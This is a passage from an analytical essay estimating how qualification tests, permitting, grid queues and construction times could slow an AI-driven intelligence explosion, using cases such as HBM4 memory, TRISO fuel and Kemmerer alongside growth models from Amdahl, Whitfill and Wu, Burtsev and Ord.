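Better design could therefore save more time than faster testing. For example, Nvidia began certifying SK Hynix's HBM4 memory in October 2025 and found small defects in some circuits, and SK Hynix delivered corrected chips in January. A flaw that required starting again with new wafers would take longer to fix. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in March 2026 that HBM4 takes over six months from the first wafer to the finished package. Suppliers can avoid some of this delay by starting production before their chips pass, but they may then have to throw the memory away.

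Most of these dates come from anonymous sources in the Korean press, and passing qualification can mean several things. Samsung announced mass production of HBM4 in February 2026. Kwon (2026), in the newspaper ETNews, reports that Jensen Huang told Korean reporters in June that all three suppliers had passed qualification and were in mass production. But in July, Samsung reportedly had no volume order from Nvidia, only payments for evaluation samples (Wang (2026), in *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*). HardverFokusz.hu (2026), a Hungarian hardware site, notes that Samsung has not confirmed the HBM4E result.

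The requirements can also change. Nvidia reportedly wants HBM4E to transfer 17 to 18 gigabits per second through each connection. Samsung's version reached at most 16 in May, and in November the company announced a paper describing a version that reaches 17, according to Park (2026) of the Korean site iNews24. It is unclear whether the faster memory is the same product that passed in September.

Nvidia kept making AI chips while Samsung was failing its HBM3E tests, because it could buy from SK Hynix, which supplied 75% of its HBM3E, and from Micron (The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months*). As long as another supplier has passed, a slow qualification mostly reduces throughput. If all three had to qualify a radically new kind of memory at the same time, delays in qualification would delay the chips that needed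 it.

### Electrical equipment in nuclear plants

Some cables, sensors and valve motors in a nuclear plant may be little used for decades and then have to work in hot steam and radiation during an accident. American rules require the plant's owner to show that important electrical equipment would still work at the end of its life.

A laboratory ages a nuclear part before simulating an accident. Technicians bake the part in an oven, expose it to radiation and shake it on a table that imitates an earthquake. They then seal it in a chamber, let in high-pressure steam and check that it keeps working. They can use extra heat to speed up the later weeks of the simulated accident, but the first hours have to run at the pace of a real one.

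The oven stage uses the same Arrhenius formula as the chip test. With an activation energy of 1.0 eV, about 24 days at 120 °C simulate 40 years at 50 °C. However, plastic and rubber insulation ages partly by reacting with oxygen. In a hot oven, the surface can use up the oxygen before it reaches the inside, which then stays flexible. Over 40 years at a lower temperature, oxygen would have time to reach all of the insulation. A fast test can therefore make the cable seem more durable than it is, and the remedy is to bake it at a lower temperature for longer.

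### Nuclear fuel

New types of nuclear fuel take the longest to qualify. Fuel has to contain its radioactive products for years while it swells and fills with gas. Researchers put samples in a test reactor, where intense radiation uses them up faster than a power plant would. They then let the samples cool, cut them open behind thick shielding, and heat some to the temperatures they would reach in an accident.

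The US Energy Department began a programme in 2002 to qualify TRISO fuel, which is made of uranium grains the size of poppy seeds coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The first irradiation test, at the Idaho National Laboratory, ran from December 2006 to November 2009, and the second from June 2010 to October 2013. In August 2020, 18 years after the programme began, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a report on how the fuel had performed in these two tests.

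The samples spent a little over six of those years in the reactor. Making the fuel, examining the samples, analysing the data and waiting for money and approval took up much of the rest, and AI could shorten some of that work. The programme could also have saved about three years by running the two irradiations at the same time, if it had been ready to start both.

Developers who use the same fuel within the tested limits can now avoid most of this wait. The gas-cooled reactors planned for the Dow site in Texas use TRISO fuel. For its Kemmerer reactor, TerraPower can draw on decades of American experience with metal fuel. An AI company that wants to move quickly would benefit from choosing a reactor whose fuel already has such a record.

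Researchers at the Idaho and Oak Ridge national laboratories are trying to shorten the irradiation by using smaller samples. The fuel's temperature limits how fast they can use it up. In a solid cylinder, the centre is hotter than the surface by *qr*²/(4κ), where *q* is the heat produced per unit of volume, *r* the radius and κ the thermal conductivity. Halving the radius allows four times as much fission in each unit of volume at the same temperature difference, so a three-year test could take nine months.

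Some changes in the fuel don't speed up in proportion to the fission rate. Gas seeps through the fuel, and the metal tube around it slowly stretches and reacts with what is inside. At four times the fission rate, these processes have only a quarter of the time, so a short test may understate them. Researchers therefore combine small, fast tests with computer models and confirm the predictions with a few full-size samples. NRC guidance from 2022 allows models as part of the evidence, but applicants must compare them with experimental data covering the conditions in the reactor.

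### AI predictions in place of tests

Chipmakers already replace some measurements with predictions. In virtual metrology, a program estimates properties such as a layer's thickness from the tool's sensor readings, so engineers need to measure only some of the wafers. Lam Research, which makes tools for chip factories, published an experiment in 2023 in which people and algorithms competed to tune a simulated manufacturing step. The cheapest approach, in which an expert did the early work and an algorithm finished it, cost half as much as the best expert alone. AI systems are much better now and might no longer need the expert.

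In late 2025, Samsung and Nvidia announced plans for an "AI Megafactory" that would use more than 50,000 Nvidia processors in chip production. Samsung was still due to send Nvidia physical samples of its HBM4 memory for final verification within weeks of the announcement, even though Nvidia has good reason to believe in AI for manufacturing. Samsung's faster HBM4E has built-in circuits that check signals and voltage while the memory is still on the wafer. These circuits can reveal a fault before packaging, but they measure the chip rather than predict how it will age.

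Neither Nvidia nor the NRC is known to have accepted an AI prediction as a full substitute for a qualification test. But the NRC's long-standing rule for electrical equipment lets owners rely on analysis if data from partial tests support it. The agency's new rule on data from demonstration reactors may also spare applicants some experiments. A good AI model could probably reduce the number of tests in the same way.

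To replace the remaining tests, a supplier would need to show that the model's earlier predictions came true, which takes years for ageing. The supplier can get some of this evidence from old parts by using the model to predict past failures that were not in its training data. This works less well for new materials, where an automated AI research system would need it most. A supplier that trusts its model could offer to pay for any failures. That might satisfy a chip buyer, who mainly stands to lose money, but it would not satisfy a nuclear regulator.

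## Which delays an automated research system could shorten

Ageing tests are slow for physical reasons, but much of the delay in the other cases comes from paperwork, queues and getting people to agree. An automated AI research system is AI that does an AI laboratory's research and engineering with little or no human labour. It could write a permit application in hours, but a county board would still have to vote on it.

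### Five kinds of time

The table splits each case into five kinds of time, in months. A question mark means the evidence for the split is weak, usually because the figure is a rough share of a longer period or comes from different projects than the rest of the row.

| Case | Documents | Computation | Queue | Consent and legal notice | Building or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant joining the grid | 3 (?) | 15 (?) | 10 or more (?) | 8 (?) | 35 (?) |
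| Data centre joining the Texas grid | 1 (?) | 9, as planned (?) | Up to 3 (?) | 4 or more | 12 to 43 |
| Gas turbines in Southaven | 5, with computation (?) | See documents | None for rented turbines | 3 | 6 |
| Reactor at Kemmerer | 20, with computation (?) | See documents | None recorded | 3 | 60, as planned |
| American chip factory | 14, with design and consent (?) | See documents | None recorded | See documents | 24, then 6 to 8 of trial production |
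| TRISO nuclear fuel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 75 in the reactor, out of 216 in total |

The power plant row is the least certain. It adds PJM's study times to the 35-month median from agreement to operation that Rand and colleagues found, so its total is longer than the typical wait. Some of those 35 months go to getting state permits and contracts to sell the power. For reactors and chip factories, neither the NRC nor the builder Exyte separates the time people spend on documents from the time computers spend on calculations. The Kemmerer row leaves out the years TerraPower spent preparing its application.

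Building is the largest item in the first five rows. Documents and computation, which AI could speed up most easily, take about a quarter of the time for the power plant and for Kemmerer. For the chip factory, they take at most 37% of the 38 months before the first wafers, and probably much less, because the 37% includes waiting for permits.

### The formula for a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

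new time = *T*[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

*T* is the original time, *p* is the fraction of that time that is sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that fraction gets. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it applies only to the critical path.

The median wait for a grid connection was 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026). The next table applies the formula to that wait, using rough values of *p* from the power plant row above.

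| What gets faster | *p* | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and computation | 0.25 | 52.5 months | 46.5 | 45.2 | 45 |
| Those and the queue | 0.4 | 48 months | 38.4 | 36.2 | 36 |
| Those and consent | 0.5 | 45 months | 33 | 30.3 | 30 |
| Nearly everything, including most of the building | 0.9 | 33 months | 11.4 | 6.5 | 6 |

The time saved is *Tp*(1 − 1/*s*), where *Tp* is the original duration of the accelerated work and *s* is the speed-up factor, so a tenfold speed-up achieves 90% of the maximum saving. If AI speeds up only documents and computation, going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves less than six weeks. Clearing the queue ten times faster as well would save another eight months.

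Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of time saved, but if AI made documents and computation eight times faster, the grid connection would still take 47 months. An infinitely fast AI would save only two more months. To get the wait below a year, AI would have to speed up more than 80% of the process, however fast it was.

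A similar formula for the whole economy gives a more hopeful result. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates what happens if AI makes all but a fraction *f* of tasks practically free. Output then rises by a factor of *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. With a tenth of tasks left to people and a pessimistic ρ of −2, output rises about 32-fold. As ρ becomes more negative, the factor falls toward 10, which is also the limit in Amdahl's law when *p* is 0.9.

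The economy can do better than Amdahl's law suggests because plenty of one thing partly makes up for a shortage of another. If legal services stay expensive but houses become cheap, people can buy more housing. A permit procedure allows much less substitution, since more or better environmental studies cannot replace a missing signature.

### Designing around the permit

AI might save more time by finding designs that need fewer approvals. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) examined about 31,500 federal environmental reviews of energy projects and found that 91% used a categorical exclusion, the lightest level of review. That figure includes government actions of every size, so a gigawatt power plant might not qualify for an exclusion. Larger solar projects were more likely to get a full review than smaller ones.

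A large project can sometimes use a tiered review, in which the agency first studies a whole region or programme and then examines only what is new about each project. Clean Air Task Force found that tiered impact statements took less time than standard ones, but that agencies rarely use tiering for low-carbon energy.

Existing grid connections offer another shortcut. MISO, SPP and PJM let a new plant skip the full queue and take over a retiring plant's connection, as long as this does not make things worse for the grid. Some operators also let a new plant share a connection whose owner seldom uses all of it. According to Campbell and colleagues, MISO has proposed going further for plants that supply a customer at the same point and send nothing to the grid. Such a plant could get its agreement within months. An AI company could have its system check every ageing power station in the country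 for spare grid capacity, gas supply and land. However, the number of good sites is limited, and competitors could run the same search.

Regulators also try to stop companies from avoiding a permit through changes that exist only on paper. The NAACP estimates that xAI's first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit almost seven times the threshold for a major source of pollution. xAI could have stayed below the threshold by spreading the turbines over seven sites. But American air rules generally treat neighbouring plants with one owner as a single source, so the sites would have had to be well apart, each with its own gas line and power line. xAI could also have cut emissions by more than 85%, but that would have meant waiting for better pollution controls.

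### AI tools inside permitting agencies

Agencies could use AI to review applications faster. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing a set of tools called PermitAI for federal environmental reviews. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that searches past reviews and a program that sorts public comments by concern and shows officials which passages it relied on. The search tool can spare an analyst from reading four or five old impact statements to find a comparable project, according to Inside EPA (2025).

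PNNL has also tested how well AI agents draft sections of impact statements. The Department of Energy reports that the agents save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. PNNL (2026) calls the results promising but says the systems still need human oversight. If drafting took half of a two-year review, a 15% saving would shorten the review by less than two months. Newer models could probably save much more of the drafting time, but they wouldn't shorten the year spent on the rest of the review.

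AI may already be shortening nuclear reviews. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says that it is (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026). Three months earlier, Sall had said that the agency was adopting AI in "small steps" because going too fast would set it back (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026).

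AI's share of the improvement is unclear. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists five completed reviews of civilian reactors, including Kemmerer. The agency planned to spend a total of 108 months on them and spent 89, a saving of about 18%. It finished the earliest in 2023, before it made much use of AI. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months to parallel reviews, better management and earlier work with the advisory committee.

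In a more ambitious proposal from Argonne National Laboratory, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) projects that a new AI-assisted process could cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. A 65% cut to Kemmerer's 18-month staff review would save about one of the seven years between application and completion. Dave says adoption would take political will.

Mistakes could offset part of the time saved. In the Everstar test, the AI tool sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit, which a plant must never exceed, from the plant's normal operating range, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*. A reviewer who finds the two confused in one place has good reason to check every number in the document.

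Agencies also need people to act on what the tools produce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), a comment on the permitting bill in Congress, argues that faster permitting depends on Congress giving agencies enough money to rebuild their staff. AI makes this more important, because drafts produced faster would still have to wait for officials to approve them.

### Better tests and construction robots

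Building and testing take the most time, so even a modest speed-up there could save more time than perfecting the paperwork. Better-designed tests could save months on chips and years on nuclear fuel, although tests must still run long enough to show how parts wear out.

Robots could save more time by speeding up construction. Halving the 60 months planned for building Kemmerer would save 30 months, which is longer than its licensing took. An American chip factory that takes 38 months would take 24 if permits and design were instant, and 12 if robots also halved the construction time. Robots can work through the night, which would give American sites an advantage that Taiwanese builders already have.

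The software for such robots is still at an early stage. *Frontier Systems for the Physical World* (Hsu, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes general-purpose robot models as making real progress but not yet having the reliable growth of language models. Because a16z invests in technology companies, it is unlikely to be too pessimistic about the field. An automated AI research system could improve the software quickly, but manufacturers would have to build the robots in large numbers before the robots could speed up many projects.

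Robots also cannot speed up everything on a building site. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, and a robot crew would have to wait for a transformer just as a human crew does. Robots would speed up grid upgrades only if the owners of the transmission lines used them too.

### Moving the project elsewhere

A company that cannot get permission to build in one place can build in another. Its AI can compare locations quickly, but each one requires its own approvals.

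China builds chip factories and reactors faster than the United States, and it has the suppliers and workers to build many at once. An American AI company would need the Chinese government's permission to build there, and American export controls restrict which chips and chipmaking tools it could bring. A Taiwanese chipmaker would also need its own government's consent, as TSMC did to build in Arizona.

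The Gulf states have gas, money and governments that can approve a large data centre quickly. Sending the most advanced American chips there can require an export licence, so a developer who avoids a county board in the United States may still need approval from Washington. Officials could grant the licence quickly if they trusted the buyer. Gulf developers also order large turbines from the same few manufacturers as everyone else, so building there does not avoid the turbine backlog.

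Building on federal land in the United States may exempt a project from local zoning, and a single agency can offer the whole site. But leasing the land is a federal action, which can trigger an environmental review that a private site would not have needed. The project still needs air permits and a grid connection. *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, developers still had no general federal fast track for data centres, and that the rules had become more fragmented than ever.

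Some people would go further and create zones with few rules. Pueyo (2025), in *We Should Turn Starbase Into a Special Economic Zone*, models the proposal on Shenzhen, a Chinese city that grew into a technology centre after the government exempted it from most regulation in 1980. Congress would have to exempt an American zone from the Clean Air Act or the Atomic Energy Act. Once it did, every project in the zone would benefit, so the zone might be worth the wait for a company planning dozens of projects.

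A data centre in orbit would have no neighbours or grid connection, but in the United States it would still need a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration and permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio frequencies, which countries coordinate internationally. The Outer Space Treaty also makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what their companies do in space.

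The larger obstacle is building the orbital data centre. One gigawatt would take roughly 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Since there is no air or water to carry heat away, it would also need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, if they ran at 60 °C and gave off heat from both sides. A company would have to manufacture and launch all of this, and show that the chips survive vibration and radiation, because repairs would be difficult. Moving to orbit would therefore replace the delay in getting consent with one in manufacturing and testing. That could be worthwhile for a company with its own rockets and several years to prepare.

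### More applications and better objections

If AI makes applications easier to prepare, developers will file more of them. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of projects waiting divided by the number that leave each year. Suppose a grid operator has 300 projects waiting and processes 100 a year, so the average wait is three years. If AI lets it process 300 a year, the wait falls to one year. But if developers file enough applications to keep 900 projects in the queue, the wait is three years again, and most of the additional work goes into projects that nobody will build.

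American generator queues refill easily. Developers withdrew 245 gigawatts from them in the first half of 2026 and applied to connect another 224, according to Interconnection.fyi. Campbell and colleagues argue that studies are repeated because projects withdraw and the grid is short of room, and that automation alone, as in MISO's first phase, does not remove these causes.

Grid operators can respond by limiting how much they study. MISO is introducing a cap for each zone at half of its electricity demand, and California's grid operator scores projects on readiness and studies only those that score highest. These limits should shorten the queue, but some developers will then wait to enter it instead. Higher fees also discourage speculation, although AI companies can pay them more easily than most.

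One queue can also slow another. Campbell and colleagues warn that the large number of data centre applications in Texas may delay power plants, because ERCOT's staff handle both and the models overlap. An AI company that applied for a hundred data centres could therefore delay the plants meant to supply them.

Opponents of a project can also use AI. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* raises concerns about how agencies will use PermitAI, but says a searchable archive of old reviews could help advocates and the public understand past decisions. A neighbourhood group that cannot afford an engineer could ask an AI to check the noise model in a 1,000-page application and draft a technical objection. Some of these objections will be right, and finding a real flaw before construction can save time and protect people.

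Agencies have to consider substantive comments, so if AI helped them answer comments ten times faster but also helped the public submit ten times as many substantive ones, the process would take just as long. Lawsuits could increase too, and although AI can write a brief overnight, a judge needs time to read both sides and hold a hearing. AI might also help a developer find changes the neighbours would accept, such as a noise limit or, as with Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona, a more remote site.

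### Will institutions hold or yield?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that institutions will not speed up to match AI. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption takes decades because people and organizations must change how they work. For example, factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners rearranged them around production lines.

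The need for safety slows adoption further. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe before developers could start a larger one. When the company Cruise was less careful, it lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators and markets will impose similar limits wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

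The essay is mainly about the use of AI in the economy. It explicitly allows for AI methods to improve arbitrarily fast, so its argument does not rule out a software explosion on chips that a company already owns. The argument applies much better to factories and reactors, where an error can injure people or ruin expensive equipment. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later essay, adds that people too readily cite "competitive pressures" to dismiss court cases, legal compliance and political opposition.

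Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they have reservations. They define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% in a year. AI could multiply output many times over and give a country a decisive military advantage, so governments would have strong reasons to allow it and to fear that rivals would. Restrictions would have to hold nearly everywhere for decades, even as better software made AI cheaper to train. They therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear energy.

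Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally, until the government repealed the bans. But a gigawatt power plant is too large to hide from the county that has to approve it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this point, noting that the large physical footprint of AI computing makes it easier to regulate. They also discuss rules on training and using AI rather than construction permits, so their conclusion only partly applies here.

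In the six cases, Mississippi's regulator yielded on xAI's turbines, the EPA on the shell of TSMC's factory, Congress on environmental reviews of chip factories, and the NRC on its own rules. Several recent laws and a Supreme Court ruling have also narrowed environmental review in general (Guillén 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*). In most of these examples, a single agency or legislature could decide, and few of the people who might object could block the decision.

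Consent took longer when another party also had a say. The Pentagon's appeal to national security, the clearest form of the argument from rivalry, did not end the NAACP's case against xAI. In Texas, the governor paused large data centres shortly before an election. Even with no regulator involved, Nvidia, which had other suppliers, kept rejecting Samsung's memory while AI chips were in great demand.

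The Texan pause also shows that a government in a hurry may slow AI down. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that decades of accumulated veto points have made unilateral executive action look like the solution. President Trump used such action to remove delays with his order to the NRC, while Governor Abbott's order created one. If a government came to fear an intelligence explosion, it could stop new data centres as quickly as a government that wanted one could approve them.

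Much of the disagreement is about how long a delay must be to matter. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth down for decades, and they accept that it may cause shorter delays. A three-year delay would hardly affect their argument, but it is three times as long as a one-year intelligence explosion. The cases give little reason to expect permits to hold back AI companies for decades. They suggest that delays of one to several years are quite likely wherever courts, voters or customers can withhold consent, unless the company finds a way to build without it.

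## How much physical delay slows an intelligence explosion

A three-year delay slows AI progress only if that progress has to wait for the delayed project, and it may not have to. The world already has millions of AI chips, and better software gets more out of them without a new permit, power line or factory.

### Better software on installed chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, each software improvement could speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence and agrees that this is possible, but calls the evidence preliminary. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. They also include both people who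 wrote the Forethought paper, so the two assessments are not independent.

Chips that are already installed could do the work of a very large research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, provided that AI systems matched human experts and needed no more computing power than today's models. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

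The review uses a simple model to estimate how quickly progress would speed up. In it, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averages from three fields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent software progress suggests, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

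Seventeen months is less than the 19 months Exyte gives for building a chip factory in Taiwan, and less than a third of the recent five-year wait for an American power plant. A developer who applied on the first day to build either one would not finish it until after progress had become ten times faster.

Software probably also has a lot of room to improve. In a separate model, Forethought assumes that after full automation, software efficiency could increase by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. At the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

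But the 17-month calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The values of λ and β also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on those chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If software progress did depend on added chips, it would be slower with a fixed number of chips than the historical values of λ and β imply.

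### Can researchers replace computing power?

Suppose AI multiplies the number of researchers by a million while the number of chips stays the same. The researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but they cannot run a million times as many experiments. How much this limits them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. σ is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

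Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing power, *K*, and research labour, *L*, into a total research effort:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ is the relative importance of computing power. The table shows how research effort changes when γ is one half and computing power stays fixed.

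| Researchers multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 | 2 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2 times | 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Research effort in this example never more than doubles, so a software explosion would die out unless ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves. When σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough.

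Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The size of this response gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

As the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works on them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could afford. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

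The two estimates differ because one measures the price of a calculation, which fell, and the other measures the price of a full-size experiment, which rose. Suppose a calculation becomes ten times cheaper, but the model worth testing becomes a hundred times larger. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing, it is taking advantage of a lower price by the first measure, but by the second it is paying more for something it cannot do without.

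Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the simple version's result, which should not have happened if that version were right. The version with large experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu knew only that OpenAI spent about a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

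Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power "mixed". If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this, which would let them run more useful experiments on the same chips. Settling the question would require AI companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

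If labour can replace computing power, an intelligence explosion could be well advanced before any new permit mattered. If it cannot, even the software loop would need more chips from early on.

### Physical headroom

Running the resulting AI also takes computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats this as a limit separate from research, with the installed chips determining how much of the software's potential companies can use.

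Burtsev measures physical headroom as the capacity installed when software is first good enough for human-level AI, divided by the capacity such an AI needs. Headroom of 2 means companies have twice the capacity they need at that point, and headroom below 1 means human-level AI can't run until more is built.

In the example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and capacity grows continuously at a rate of 0.25 per year, or about 28% a year. With headroom *F*, building enough for superintelligence takes ln(100/*F*)/0.25 years. In the scenario that Burtsev uses, software needs 11.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The formula then gives these delays:

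| Headroom | Further growth needed | Years to build it | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 times | 10.1 | None |
| 2 | 50 times | 15.6 | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 133 times | 19.6 | 7.7 years |

With the lowest headroom, human-level AI itself arrives more than a year late.

Construction matters more when software improves faster. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months. Even with headroom of 8, companies would then wait about ten years for the chips to run it.

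This result depends almost entirely on the factor of 100, which Burtsev chose as an illustration. Better software usually reduces the computing power that a given ability requires. If superintelligence needed only eight times as much computing power as human-level AI, headroom of 8 would be enough to run it immediately. The assumed growth of 28% a year is also far slower than recent growth.

### Generation times and infinite growth

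Some models of an intelligence explosion predict infinite growth by a particular date. Few if any researchers expect that to happen, but these models describe a much sharper acceleration than models without this property. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that whether a model predicts infinite growth by a particular date depends on the generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once.

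Suppose AI doubles the speed of computers, and the faster computers then do the next round of research in half the time. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These times add up to no more than four years, so in this model computer speed doubles infinitely many times within that period.

Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit.

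A fixed minimum delay per round of improvement rules out infinite improvement in a finite time. If each round takes at least six months, at most two rounds fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. If each round needs a new building, a legal notice period or a test of fixed length would be enough to set such a minimum.

Growth can still be enormous. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. After five rounds, it has grown to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This takes two and a half years if each round lasts six months, and 15 years if each lasts three years.

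Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they probably run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also advance. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while generation times fall, settle at a fast but steady rate once they reach their minimum, and then level off. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

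Adding researchers cannot always shorten a round of research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. An accurate simulator would let them test many ideas at once. Whether automated research keeps accelerating therefore depends partly on how fast such tools improve. Trammell adds that hardly anyone has studied this.

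In Burtsev's model, the length of the improvement cycle limits how fast improvements can amplify. Suppose each improvement leads to *R* times as much further improvement one cycle later, after allowing for the increasing difficulty of research. The amplification rate then cannot exceed ln(*R*)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle in years, however much research effort companies add. With *R* = 2, a six-month cycle allows at most one doubling every six months, and a three-year cycle at most one every three years. A longer cycle lowers the limit but does not affect whether improvements amplify at all, which in this model depends on whether *R* is above 1.

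### When every round has to wait

A simple equation gives a rough idea of how much a repeated delay slows physical growth. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *K*(*t*) be the amount of productive capacity at time *t*, including factories, power plants and data centres. If this capacity helps to build more of itself, and each project takes *L* years from start to finish, then

*K*′(*t*) = *aK*(*t* − *L*)

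The left side is the capacity that opens each year. It depends on how much capacity existed *L* years earlier, when developers started the projects that are now opening. The constant *a* is the amount of new capacity that each existing unit can start per year.

To find the growth rate *g*, suppose that *K* grows as e^(*gt*). Substituting this into the equation gives *g* = *a*e^(−*gL*), or *gL*e^(*gL*) = *aL*. The Lambert function *W* is defined as the solution of *W*e^*W* = *x*, so

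*g* = *W*(*aL*)/*L*

and capacity doubles every ln(2)/*g* years.

| Value of *a*, per year | Doubling time with no delay | With a 2-year delay | With a 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.93 years | 8.21 | 9.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 1.63 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.07 years | 0.63 | 1.03 |

At *a* = 0.1, which is closer to the growth of an ordinary economy, a four-year delay makes doubling take about a third longer. At *a* = 1, doubling takes more than three times as long, and at *a* = 10 it takes almost fifteen times as long. A permit procedure that barely affects growth today could therefore severely constrain an economy that robots were expanding quickly.

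Delay would also limit how much growth sped up if AI raised *a*. If robots and better designs made capacity ten times as productive, growth would be ten times as fast without delay, but only a little over twice as fast with a four-year delay.

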